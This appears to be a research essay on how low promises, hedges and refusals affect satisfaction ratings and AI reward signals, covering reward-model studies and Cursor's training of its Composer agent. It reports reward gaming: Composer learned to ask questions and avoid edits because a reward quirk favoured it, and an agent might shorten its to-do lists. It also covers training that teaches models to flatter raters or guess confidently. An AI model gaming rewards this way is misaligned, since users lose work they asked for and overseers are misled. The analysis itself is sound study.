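Waiting times give better evidence, because a provider can change the estimate without changing the service. In *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022) built a program to predict each patient's wait at a Chicago emergency department. Some patients heard the median prediction, which half of patients should beat. Others heard a longer estimate, like those some restaurant hosts quote. It was either the 70th percentile, which 70% of patients should beat, or the 90th.

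Patients who were told the median wait were no more satisfied than patients who were given no estimate. Both longer estimates raised satisfaction, and the 70th percentile raised it more. According to Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*, satisfaction averaged 21% higher among patients who received an estimate. Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that the test ran for four consecutive weeks, with a different policy each week. A quiet week or a good team on duty could therefore explain part of the difference.

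Ansari and colleagues explain the result with two opposing effects. A long estimate is unpleasant to hear and to sit through, but it makes the actual wait less likely to disappoint. As an invented example, suppose a patient's satisfaction falls by 2 points for each minute beyond the estimate and rises by 1 for each minute saved, while hearing a longer estimate lowers it by 1.3 per added minute. If the estimate is the median wait, adding a minute gains 2 points for half the patients and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.5, which exceeds the 1.3 lost. At the 70th percentile the average gain is exactly 1.3, and beyond that, adding minutes lowers average satisfaction. A moderate overestimate can therefore do better than both an accurate estimate and an extreme one.

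The hospital might get much of the benefit without underpromising, by telling patients that "seven in ten patients like you are seen within 90 minutes".

A low promise can reduce an online shop's sales and profits. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Sooner or Later?*, varied the delivery estimates on the website Collage.com without changing the actual delivery speed. Across 212,340 transactions, promising delivery a day sooner raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%, and promising it a day later lowered both by similar amounts. The faster promise also led to more returns and fewer repeat customers. This is the trade-off in Kopalle and Lehmann's model, and during the test the extra sales outweighed those losses.

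Food delivery depends more on repeat orders. *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* reports that customers of a large platform were more likely to order again after a delivery that beat its estimate, and less likely after one that missed it. Lateness may have the larger effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Food Delivery Apps* describes nearly 41,000 meal deliveries in Hangzhou, where customers punished lateness severely. If customers care little about getting a meal early, a cautious estimate is useful mainly because fewer meals miss it.

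Airlines have padded their schedules for decades. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, examined 43 million US flights on routes that the same airlines flew throughout 1997 to 2017. The average scheduled time rose from 142.5 to 150.6 minutes, while the average actual time rose only from 140.9 to 145.2. They attribute more than 45% of the increase in scheduled time to airlines adding minutes so that they would arrive on time more often. Airlines tended to shorten their scheduled times when a competitor joined a route, perhaps because passengers could now choose a flight that looked faster.

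Some schedule padding is sensible because spare minutes stop one late flight from delaying the next, as the trade publication AirInsight explains. But airlines also pad to improve their published punctuality. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, studied three airlines that became required to report their punctuality. The three lengthened their schedules by 1.4 minutes on average, and rivals on the same routes lengthened theirs by about 2.3 minutes. Actual flight times did not change, but punctuality improved by 15% among airlines that were already reporting.

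Passengers seem to judge airlines against what they expect. Forbes (2008), in *The Effect of Service Quality and Expectations on Customer Complaints*, found that, for the same actual quality, airlines drew more complaints when passengers had reason to expect better. But Yimga and Gorjidooz (2019), in *Airline schedule padding and consumer choice behavior*, estimate that schedule padding leaves passengers worse off overall.

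### Beating a promise may earn nothing

In experiments by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley, people gave little credit for exceeding a promise. In one, 60 students earned money for solving puzzles, and each had a partner who promised to solve ten of them. The researchers secretly told the partners to solve five, ten or fifteen. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students' happiness was about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one, according to a chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises*. Students whose partners solved fifteen didn't think those partners had worked harder.

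Gneezy distinguishes promises from expectations. Time reports that in another experiment, people were happier when a result beat their expectations than when it only met them. A promise is a kind of social contract, and people may ask only that it be kept. This could explain why padding worked in the emergency department, where patients heard a forecast rather than a promise. It also suggests that an assistant would gain more from a pessimistic forecast ("this will probably take an hour") than from a modest commitment ("I will fix this one function").

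### An assistant whose user has already arrived

Kopalle and Lehmann built their model for advertisers, so applying it to an AI assistant is an inference. In the model, the main reason to promise a lot is to win first uses. The main difference with an assistant is that someone who has typed a request has already chosen it, so nothing it says after that can lose that first use.

The tire study's estimates imply that, for someone who has already bought the tires, lowering the expectation from accurate to 10,000 miles too low raises satisfaction by 0.75 points. If that customer would otherwise have had a 30% chance of buying again, the chance rises to about 41%, even after allowing for the part of the low expectation that remains. So although a firm seeking new customers would benefit from a 20% exaggeration under the same estimates, a provider that already has customers would benefit from understatement.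 This again assumes that contrast is as strong as the tire study found and that there is no assimilation. With the GPT and Claude models that Morabito and colleagues tested, assimilation seems to have been at least as strong as contrast.

A low promise can also lead users to leave or to ask for less. A user who hears that a job is probably too hard may give up or try a competitor. Emory University's *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* reports that Amazon's shoppers did this when it quoted deliveries of a month. Users who leave often give no rating. Others may stay but lower their request. Someone who wanted a website redesigned might settle for a new color scheme, which the assistant does well, and give it a thumbs-up. The rating then counts as a success even though the user didn't get most of what they came for.

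### How quickly a low promise wears off

Experience corrects low expectations as well as high ones. Suppose an assistant's work is worth a 7, its first message leads the user to expect a 5, and after each task the user's expectation moves halfway towards what they experienced. The gap of 2 shrinks to 1 before the second task and 0.5 before the third. At the tire shoppers' faster rate of learning, it would shrink to 0.6 and then 0.18.

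Low expectations may last longer than that. In two shopping experiments from 1995, Kopalle and Lehmann found that people accepted bad news about a product more readily than good news. If each good result closed only 30% of the gap between a user's expectation and the actual quality, the gap would still be about 1 after two tasks.

The assistant can also repeat the low promise before each task. If the user then weighs the new warning and their own experience equally, and still moves halfway afterwards, the gap goes from 2 to 1.5 and then settles at about 1.3. It never closes as long as the user keeps believing the warnings. Laurens Debo, one of the emergency department researchers, doubts that people would keep believing them. If a hospital always adds 30 minutes to its wait estimates, patients will eventually subtract 30 minutes. Users of an assistant that calls all its work a rough draft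 will probably learn to ignore the phrase, even when the draft really is rough.

New users haven't yet learned to distrust an assistant's low promises, and neither have raters who see each assistant only briefly. A training process that draws its ratings mostly from short encounters could therefore keep rewarding low promises after regular users have stopped believing them.

### What the rating covers

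Whether training can reward a low promise at all depends on what people rate. When a rater compares two answers to the same message, the shared expectation cancels in the illustrative model. It doesn't quite cancel in Kopalle and Lehmann's equation, because of the squared term. The difference in satisfaction between answers A and B is:

(Q_A − Q_B) × [d₁ + d₂ − d₃(Q_A + Q_B − 2E)]

A lower expectation E shrinks the bracket, so the difference in quality matters less to the rater. But with the tire estimates, the bracket stays positive unless the two answers beat the expectation by more than four points on average. The rater still prefers the better answer and gives no credit for the earlier promise.

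Training on ratings of whole conversations, by contrast, can reinforce low promises. Suppose a user asks for a business plan, and the assistant offers "a basic outline", asks some questions, and then delivers a complete plan. The delighted user gives the conversation five stars. Training on that score reinforces everything the assistant wrote in the conversation, including the offer of a basic outline. If users instead mark modest openings down, as raters often do with hedged answers, training discourages such openings.

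| What people judge | Can an earlier low promise raise the score? |
|---|---|
| Two answers to the same message | No, because both meet the same expectation |
| One answer alone | Only if training also reinforces the earlier message |
| A whole conversation | Yes, if contrast is stronger than assimilation |
| Whether the result beat expectations | Yes, even if the user's final opinion is no higher |
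| Whether the user comes back | Yes, unless the promise drives users away or they learn to discount it |

### Flattering comparisons after the work is done

An assistant that compares finished work with a low standard avoids most of the drawbacks of a low promise, because the user can no longer give up on the job or ask for a smaller one. The comparison is also part of the answer, so it can affect which of two answers a rater prefers. Suppose two answers contain the same program, which is much faster than the old one but much slower than a standard library. One answer mentions only the old program, and the other also mentions the library. A rater who knows the library will prefer the second answer, but one who doesn't may prefer the first, and training would then discourage the more useful answer.

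The evidence that such comparisons raise ratings is indirect. The closest example is airline punctuality. An airline that says it landed "ten minutes early" is comparing the flight with a schedule it wrote itself, and Forbes and colleagues found that airlines can improve their punctuality record just by changing the schedule. But that record doesn't measure passengers' opinions. Mannion's study of knee patients suggests that the choice of comparison also affects satisfaction, since many patients were satisfied despite unmet expectations, probably because they compared the new knee with the old one.

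Comparing a result with the starting point can be honest. A patient wants to know how much their knee has improved, and a programmer wants to know how much time the new code saves. The comparison becomes misleading when the assistant knows of a more relevant standard and leaves it out, or picks whichever baseline makes the work look best.

### Rewards that the assistant can influence

A system that makes low promises or flattering comparisons changes the judgment that determines its reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal way to describe this. Training is usually modelled with a fixed function that gives each action a reward, but in this paper the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. A user's expectation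 fits this definition, although the paper is mostly about preferences.

If a person's state can change, someone has to choose which state to use when judging outcomes. The paper's main example is Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob gives the first conspiracy video a reward of −100, but watching it changes him, and he gives each later one +100. A system that adds up the rewards Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They also describe final reward, which scores everything by the person's state at the end, and initial reward, which uses their state at the start.

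The choice greatly affects low promises. In the illustrative model with weak assimilation, lowering the expectation from 7 to 5 raised satisfaction by 0.4. Suppose that the low promise also lowers the user's satisfaction by 1 point when they hear it, and that the user then returns with more tasks, with their expectation moving halfway towards their experience after each one.

Under real-time reward, the system loses 1 point by making the lower promise, then gains 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on over successive tasks. These gains never total more than 0.8, so they don't make up for the loss however far ahead the system plans. If the low expectation didn't fade, the system would gain 0.4 on every task and more than make up for the loss from the third task on.

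Under final reward, the lower promise raises the assistant's reward from the first task. The user rates that task after finishing it, when their expectation is already 5 and their displeasure at hearing the promise no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues say the standard method of training language models on human judgments is closest to this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. They argue that such training can teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The emergency department results suggest that real people don't forget their displeasure so completely. Patients who heard very long estimates were less satisfied than those who heard moderate ones, even though most were seen sooner than they had been told.

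Under initial reward, the result is judged against the user's original expectation of 7, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering it. An evaluator could approximate this by asking what the user expects before the assistant says anything. But the rule also gives no credit for honest correction. If the user first expects a 9 and the work will be worth a 7, the result counts as a disappointment whether or not the assistant warns them.

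Training a system to look only one step ahead removes the incentive to make a low promise that raises reported satisfaction several messages later, but not the incentive to make one in the same answer as the result. It can also hide harms that take time to appear. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. If users learn to ignore an assistant's warnings, that is a similar long-term harm.

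The paper compares eight objectives and finds a serious flaw in each. The most cautious allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would like the outcome at least as much as if the AI had done nothing. This would rule out talking a user out of a feasible job they wanted done. It could also rule out much honest advice, since one version of the person disliking the outcome would be enough to block it. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

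## How raters and reward models treat hedged answers

In most measurements, reward models and people give lower scores to answers that express doubt or decline to commit. A hedge lowers the user's expectation in the same message that delivers the result, so if contrast were the stronger effect, hedged answers would earn higher ratings, and training on those ratings would produce assistants that hedge more than they need to.

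### Reward models mark doubt down

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard at the time. They took questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and worded each answer in two ways. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The rest was identical, so any difference in score came from the hedge.

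A good reward model would lower the score of a correct answer for hedging and raise the score of a wrong one. Suppose it gave 4 points to a direct correct answer, 3 to a hedged correct one, 1 to a hedged wrong one and 0 to a direct wrong one. Because the penalty and the bonus would both be one point, an assistant would score best by hedging whenever it was less than 50% sure of its answer.

All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it wasn't hedged. This held for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was the AllenAI model on one set. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

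The table shows each model's results before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | The same, corrected | Hedged wrong answer outscores direct wrong answer (mathematics) | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 3.3% | 65.8% |
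| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 1.8% | 52.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.7% | 46.0% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one on only 26.5% of the mathematics questions.

The four newer models gave hedged answers lower scores whether or not they had identified the right answer. In mathematics, they scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time, both on questions they had judged correctly and on those they had judged incorrectly. An assistant trained on such scores would get the highest reward by never hedging, even when it was unsure.

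Reward models learn from human judgments, so the penalty may partly reflect raters who like direct answers. Hedged answers in the training data may also have been worse on average, which would have made "I'm not entirely sure" a sign of a poor answer. That inference is reasonable for a stranger's answer, since people who say they are unsure are probably wrong more often. Penalizing hedges is still a bad rule for training, because an assistant can avoid the penalty by dropping the hedge without becoming more accurate.

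The test used one-sentence answers and one rather blunt hedge. A caveat about a single step in a long answer might be penalized less. Still, the results fit how at least one widely used assistant behaved in early 2025. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

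### Removing the penalty from the score

The correction works on the reward model's internal calculations. A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers, averaged the lists for the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents hedging. For each new answer, they then remove whatever part of its list lies along that direction:

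h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the original list, p is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far h extends along it. The reward model computes the score from h′, so it is much less able to use the hedge. The method needs a few hundred example questions and no retraining.

The correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The models then gave hedged and direct wrong answers nearly equal scores, though ideally the hedged ones would score higher. But the scores now depended somewhat on whether each reward model could judge the answers correctly itself. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the direct version of the correct answer usually scored higher than the hedged version on questions the model had judged correctly, while in 18 of the 20 the hedged version usually scored higher on questions it had got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a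 general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

A related test shows why removing the confidence signal can also do damage. The researchers labeled answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each reward model favored high confidence on the questions it judged correctly. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35, the highest of any model before correction, to 0.13. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the labels apparently carried useful information that the correction removed.

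Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether such an assistant would hedge at the right times. Their results do make it unlikely that training on the uncorrected scores would produce excessive hedging.

### People preferred a false answer to none

Reward models imitate human judgment and can exaggerate it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people directly, using refusals, which go further than hedges because they commit to nothing. Each of the 599 American participants saw an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. About as many of its answers were correct as false. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, either without giving a reason or saying that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting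 information.

Nahar and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals. The reported gaps imply averages of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a 5-point scale. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. They seem to have valued getting an answer, even one they trusted less.

Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with the refusals when they were rare. With two refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that chance could explain. Even the best-received refusals scored about a point below the false answers.

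Training on these ratings would teach an assistant to guess. Suppose it doesn't know the date of a battle and can either invent one or explain that its sources conflict. Users would rate the invented date higher, even if they suspected it was wrong.

### Refusals didn't make the other answers look better

An assistant might still gain from refusing if refusals made its remaining answers seem more impressive. Users might conclude that a system that declines some questions is sure of the answers it does give. Or refusals might lower their expectations, so that an ordinary answer pleasantly surprises them.

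Nahar and colleagues found that people rated the accuracy of a system's answers about the same whether it refused none, two or four of the questions. Their satisfaction with the answers and their estimates of the AI's confidence didn't change significantly either.

The averages allow a further check. Across all 18 responses, satisfaction was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with two explained ones. If two responses out of 18 score 1.91 instead of 3.38, and nothing else changes, the overall average falls by

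(2/18) × (3.38 − 1.91) ≈ 0.16

which is almost exactly the difference the researchers found. The refusals themselves account for the whole loss, with nothing left over for contrast, which would have raised satisfaction with the other 16 responses, or for assimilation, which would have lowered it.

This is evidence against a benefit from a lowered standard, but the experiment didn't test for one directly. The researchers didn't measure what participants expected, and a refusal to answer a question about tax law may not change what someone expects from a question about biology. The questions also came in random order, and the researchers didn't examine how people rated the answer right after a refusal.

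At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people disliked the individual refusals. A developer who collects a score after every answer would therefore see a large penalty for refusing, while one who surveys users at the end of a session might see none.

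The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, measured by statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". They rated a system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. An assistant tuned to please these users would guess more often, and they would be less likely than others to notice its wrong guesses.

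### Disclaimers and cautions in 29,347 rated responses

Everyday disclaimers are usually milder than a refusal. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how these disclaimers relate to ratings in PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. PRISM's 1,396 participants, who came from many countries, wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' responses to each one from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

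Chen and colleagues counted phrases in responses to the same prompt and compared their scores, controlling for length, formatting, the model that wrote the response and several other features. One count covered refusals and statements about being an AI, such as "as a language model", "I'm sorry, but" and "I cannot provide". Responses scored 2.14 points lower (plus or minus about 0.4) for each standard deviation more of this language, which is a typical amount of variation between responses to the same prompt.

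This penalty is small compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst responses to a prompt, or the 5.56-point increase associated with one standard deviation of extra length. When people later chose between two responses from the same model, the penalty for refusal and disclaimer language was even smaller, at 0.81 points. The penalty was also smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may find it more reasonable for an AI to decline to take a side.

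Cautions, counted separately using phrases such as "be careful", "consult a" and "not medical advice", made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3). If that holds in other data, training on ratings would do little to encourage or remove such warnings. An assistant that picked up the habit of ending every health answer with "consult a doctor" might keep it because it barely affects ratings.

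The analysis can't show that disclaimers cause lower ratings. Responses that contain "I cannot provide" often do leave something out, and people may be marking them down for that. The count also barely distinguishes a flat refusal from a response such as "As an AI, I don't have opinions, but here are the main arguments", which goes on to help. Neither list includes phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the results provide little evidence about how people rate expressions of doubt about an answer's correctness.

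Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback on the conversations and found that only 3% complained about refusals or evasion, while 24% asked for longer or more detailed answers. A company that relied on written complaints would probably underestimate how much refusals affect its ratings.

### Some readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty

Besides contrast, a hedge could raise ratings by making the assistant seem honest. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short advisory texts about finance, medicine and AI. The texts had either no disclaimer, one at the end in small or bold type, or one in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI texts warned that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete".

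Some participants said afterwards that such warnings made the AI seem more trustworthy. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Trust was high overall, averaging 3.94 out of 5.

These comments suggest a possible mechanism but don't show how common it is. The study was small and exploratory, and the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. That question also seems to have confused people, since those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who did.

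Research on conversations between people gives the idea more support. Ulmer and colleagues summarize experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who had hedged kept more of their listeners' trust. So the benefit of a hedge depends on the listener finding out whether the speaker was right. Raters who score an answer right after reading it often don't learn this, so their ratings reflect the hedge's weaker first impression but not its later benefit. A user who returns to the same assistant for months is more likely to discover its mistakes.

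### A hedge can also make the answer less useful

Low ratings for hedged answers don't rule out a contrast effect, because a hedge changes the answer as well as the expectation. If someone asks which of two trains to catch, "Possibly the 9:15" may lower their expectations, but it also helps them less than a definite answer would.

In the illustrative model, this loss can easily outweigh the gain. With weak assimilation, a hedge that lowers the expectation by one point adds 0.2 to satisfaction, but that gain disappears if the hedge also makes the answer worth a sixth of a point less. Hedged answers can therefore score badly even if the contrast effect is real.

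Vague wording adds to the loss. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use the word "possible" for chances anywhere from 17% to 89%. A reader told that a drug interaction is "possible" learns that the assistant has some doubt, but not whether to worry.

Hedges can help people judge an AI's answers when they appear in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces following someone's instructions. The viewers couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's messages whether it had chosen the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge to the moves they knew were wrong, viewers accepted only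 36% of the wrong moves but still 74% of the right ones.

A real assistant can't reliably identify which of its moves are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty estimates, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, the hedges could do more harm than good. People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made users less likely to accept an AI's answers but no better at judging which were correct.

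A rater who marks down badly placed hedges may therefore be responding sensibly. But the reward models Fein and colleagues tested also penalized hedges on wrong answers, where a hedge is most useful.

### Few studies put the warning before the work

An assistant might promise a basic outline and then deliver a complete business plan. The plan contains no hedge and is as useful as it would have been without the low promise. Tests that put the doubt inside the answer don't measure the effect of a low promise made before it. Side-by-side comparisons can't measure that effect either when both answers follow the same promise, since it gives raters no reason to prefer one over the other.

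The closest evidence comes from the studies of the email tool and the travel chatbot, in which reading a modest introduction before using the system sometimes led people to rate it higher. But the researchers wrote those introductions, and people may react differently when an assistant talks down its own abilities during the conversation.

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could give all participants the same task and finished result, and randomly vary only the assistant's opening message. One group would read an accurate forecast, another a pessimistic one, and a third no forecast, and all would rate the result at the end. The researchers could also score the complete conversations with reward models to see whether an early warning affects the scores as a hedge does.

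Until someone runs such a test, the evidence mainly concerns doubt expressed within answers. Training on ratings seems more likely to reduce such doubt than to increase it. Its effect on modest forecasts made at the start of a long job is much less certain.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can change a reward that favors guessing. In training where a program checks each answer, a correct answer normally earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so a guess can only help. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed this reward. Under their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses λ points.

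If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is greater than zero, the reward for "I don't know", only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to about 91%.

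Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties. Three of them show the pattern.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The smaller penalty nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. The larger one removed three-quarters of the errors but lowered the share of correct answers by about 26 points.

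A smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its overall error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether, although a copy trained without a penalty solved more than four-fifths of the puzzles. A badly chosen reward can therefore produce the excessive caution that ordinary ratings discourage.

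Telling a trained model about the penalty had little effect. The researchers told 11 leading models of 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and invited them to abstain when unsure. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

On the same scale, where a refusal is worth 0 and a correct answer 1, the satisfaction ratings from the refusal experiment make a false answer worth about 0.7. Ordinary answer-checking gives a false answer 0, and Reinforced Hesitation gives it a negative score. An assistant trained on the satisfaction ratings would therefore have a stronger incentive to guess than one trained with ordinary answer-checking.

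Reinforced Hesitation depends on a program that can recognize a wrong answer. No such program exists for most business plans or cover letters, so developers who train on these tasks still have to rely on human or automated judgments. The method also rewards declining to answer, which is different from hedging. A correct answer earns 1 point whether it opens with three caveats or none, so the reward doesn't discourage needless ones.

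### What the developers' own rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their assistants should behave, and both companies ask for honesty about uncertainty. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026 and organized them around five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes.

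*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, contains the company's rules for Claude. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists being "calibrated" among the traits Anthropic wants Claude to have, meaning that the confidence Claude expresses matches how often it is right.

These principles count against needless hedging as well as overconfidence. An assistant misstates its uncertainty when it says "I may be wrong about this" with no reason for doubt, just as it does when it presents a guess as fact. Expressions of doubt seem to lower ratings whether or not the doubt is justified, so ratings discourage needless hedging more than overconfidence.

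Developers can check whether an assistant follows the rule by comparing the accuracy of its hedged and unhedged responses to questions with known answers. Users can tell from the hedges which responses are less reliable if the assistant is right, for example, 95% of the time when it sounds sure and 60% of the time when it hedges, but not if it is right equally often in both cases.

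## Coding agents that commit to less or quote long completion times

Some coding agents, which edit files and run programs, behave in ways that look like underpromising. Cursor's agent, Composer, for a time asked users questions when it could have attempted an edit. Other agents greatly overestimate how long tasks will take. Either habit could raise ratings by lowering users' expectations, but in both cases another explanation fits the evidence better.

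### How Cursor trains Composer on its users

Cursor makes a code editor. A user describes a change, and Composer reads the code, edits it and runs commands. Cursor trains Composer partly in simulated coding environments, which imitate a computer well but a human user poorly, so it also trains on the behavior of real users. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behavior more common when it earns a high reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

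1. Cursor releases the current version of Composer to users.
2. The editor records how users respond, across billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).
3. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that it earns more reward.
5. Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
6. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

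A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day and train each one almost entirely on responses to its own work. Training on responses to an older version would be more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor infers users' opinions from what they do, without needing a thumbs-up. It judges the results of the training in a similar way. In a test on Composer 1.5, the training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and lowered the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

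### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues found that a quirk in the reward meant asking was never the worse choice. Without a correction, Composer's editing rate would have dropped steeply.

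They don't explain the quirk, but a made-up example shows how one could arise. Suppose asking a question scores 0 and making an edit that the user rejects scores -1. The table compares two possible rules for scoring edits that the user keeps.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward for editing, if a kept edit earns 1 | Average reward for editing, if a kept edit earns 0 | Reward for asking |
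|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |

If a kept edit earns a point, Composer scores highest by editing whenever the user will probably keep the result. If a kept edit earns nothing, editing can only lose points, so Composer scores highest by asking a question every time, even when the user is 90% likely to keep the edit.

Holding back can be useful in other products. Cursor Tab, an autocomplete model in the same editor, suggests code that nobody has asked for, and bad suggestions distract people. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) illustrates its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. With these rewards, the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. After training with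 a more complicated reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions but had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and lost little. Composer's users lose more when it holds back, because they don't get a change they asked for.

Cursor noticed the problem because it monitors how often Composer edits code, and it changed the reward to stabilize that rate. The researchers don't give the new formula. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 points for each question would bring back some edits. Even if a kept edit earned nothing, Composer would then score highest by editing whenever the chance of success was above 80%.

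Too large a penalty for asking questions would discourage useful ones, and Composer has many reasons to ask. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request in the company's own benchmark is 390 characters long, while the median job changes 181 lines of code. Cursor therefore tests both how Composer handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only wants an answer.

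Cursor also penalizes Composer for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. An agent can avoid this penalty by finishing the list or by writing a shorter one, so the penalty could encourage it to commit to less. Cursor doesn't report that this happened, but it would be easy to overlook because an agent that always completes a short list looks reliable.

### Composer gained without changing expectations

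Training on users' responses seems to have caused the questions. The habit appeared under a reward that favored it, and Cursor dealt with it by changing the reward. This evidence is more direct than what exists for most habits of deployed assistants, because developers rarely publish what they rewarded.

But even if users' expectations and their judgments of each edit had stayed the same, Composer would still have scored better by skipping the edits they were likely to reject. The share of its edits that users kept might also have risen, because fewer of the remaining edits were risky.

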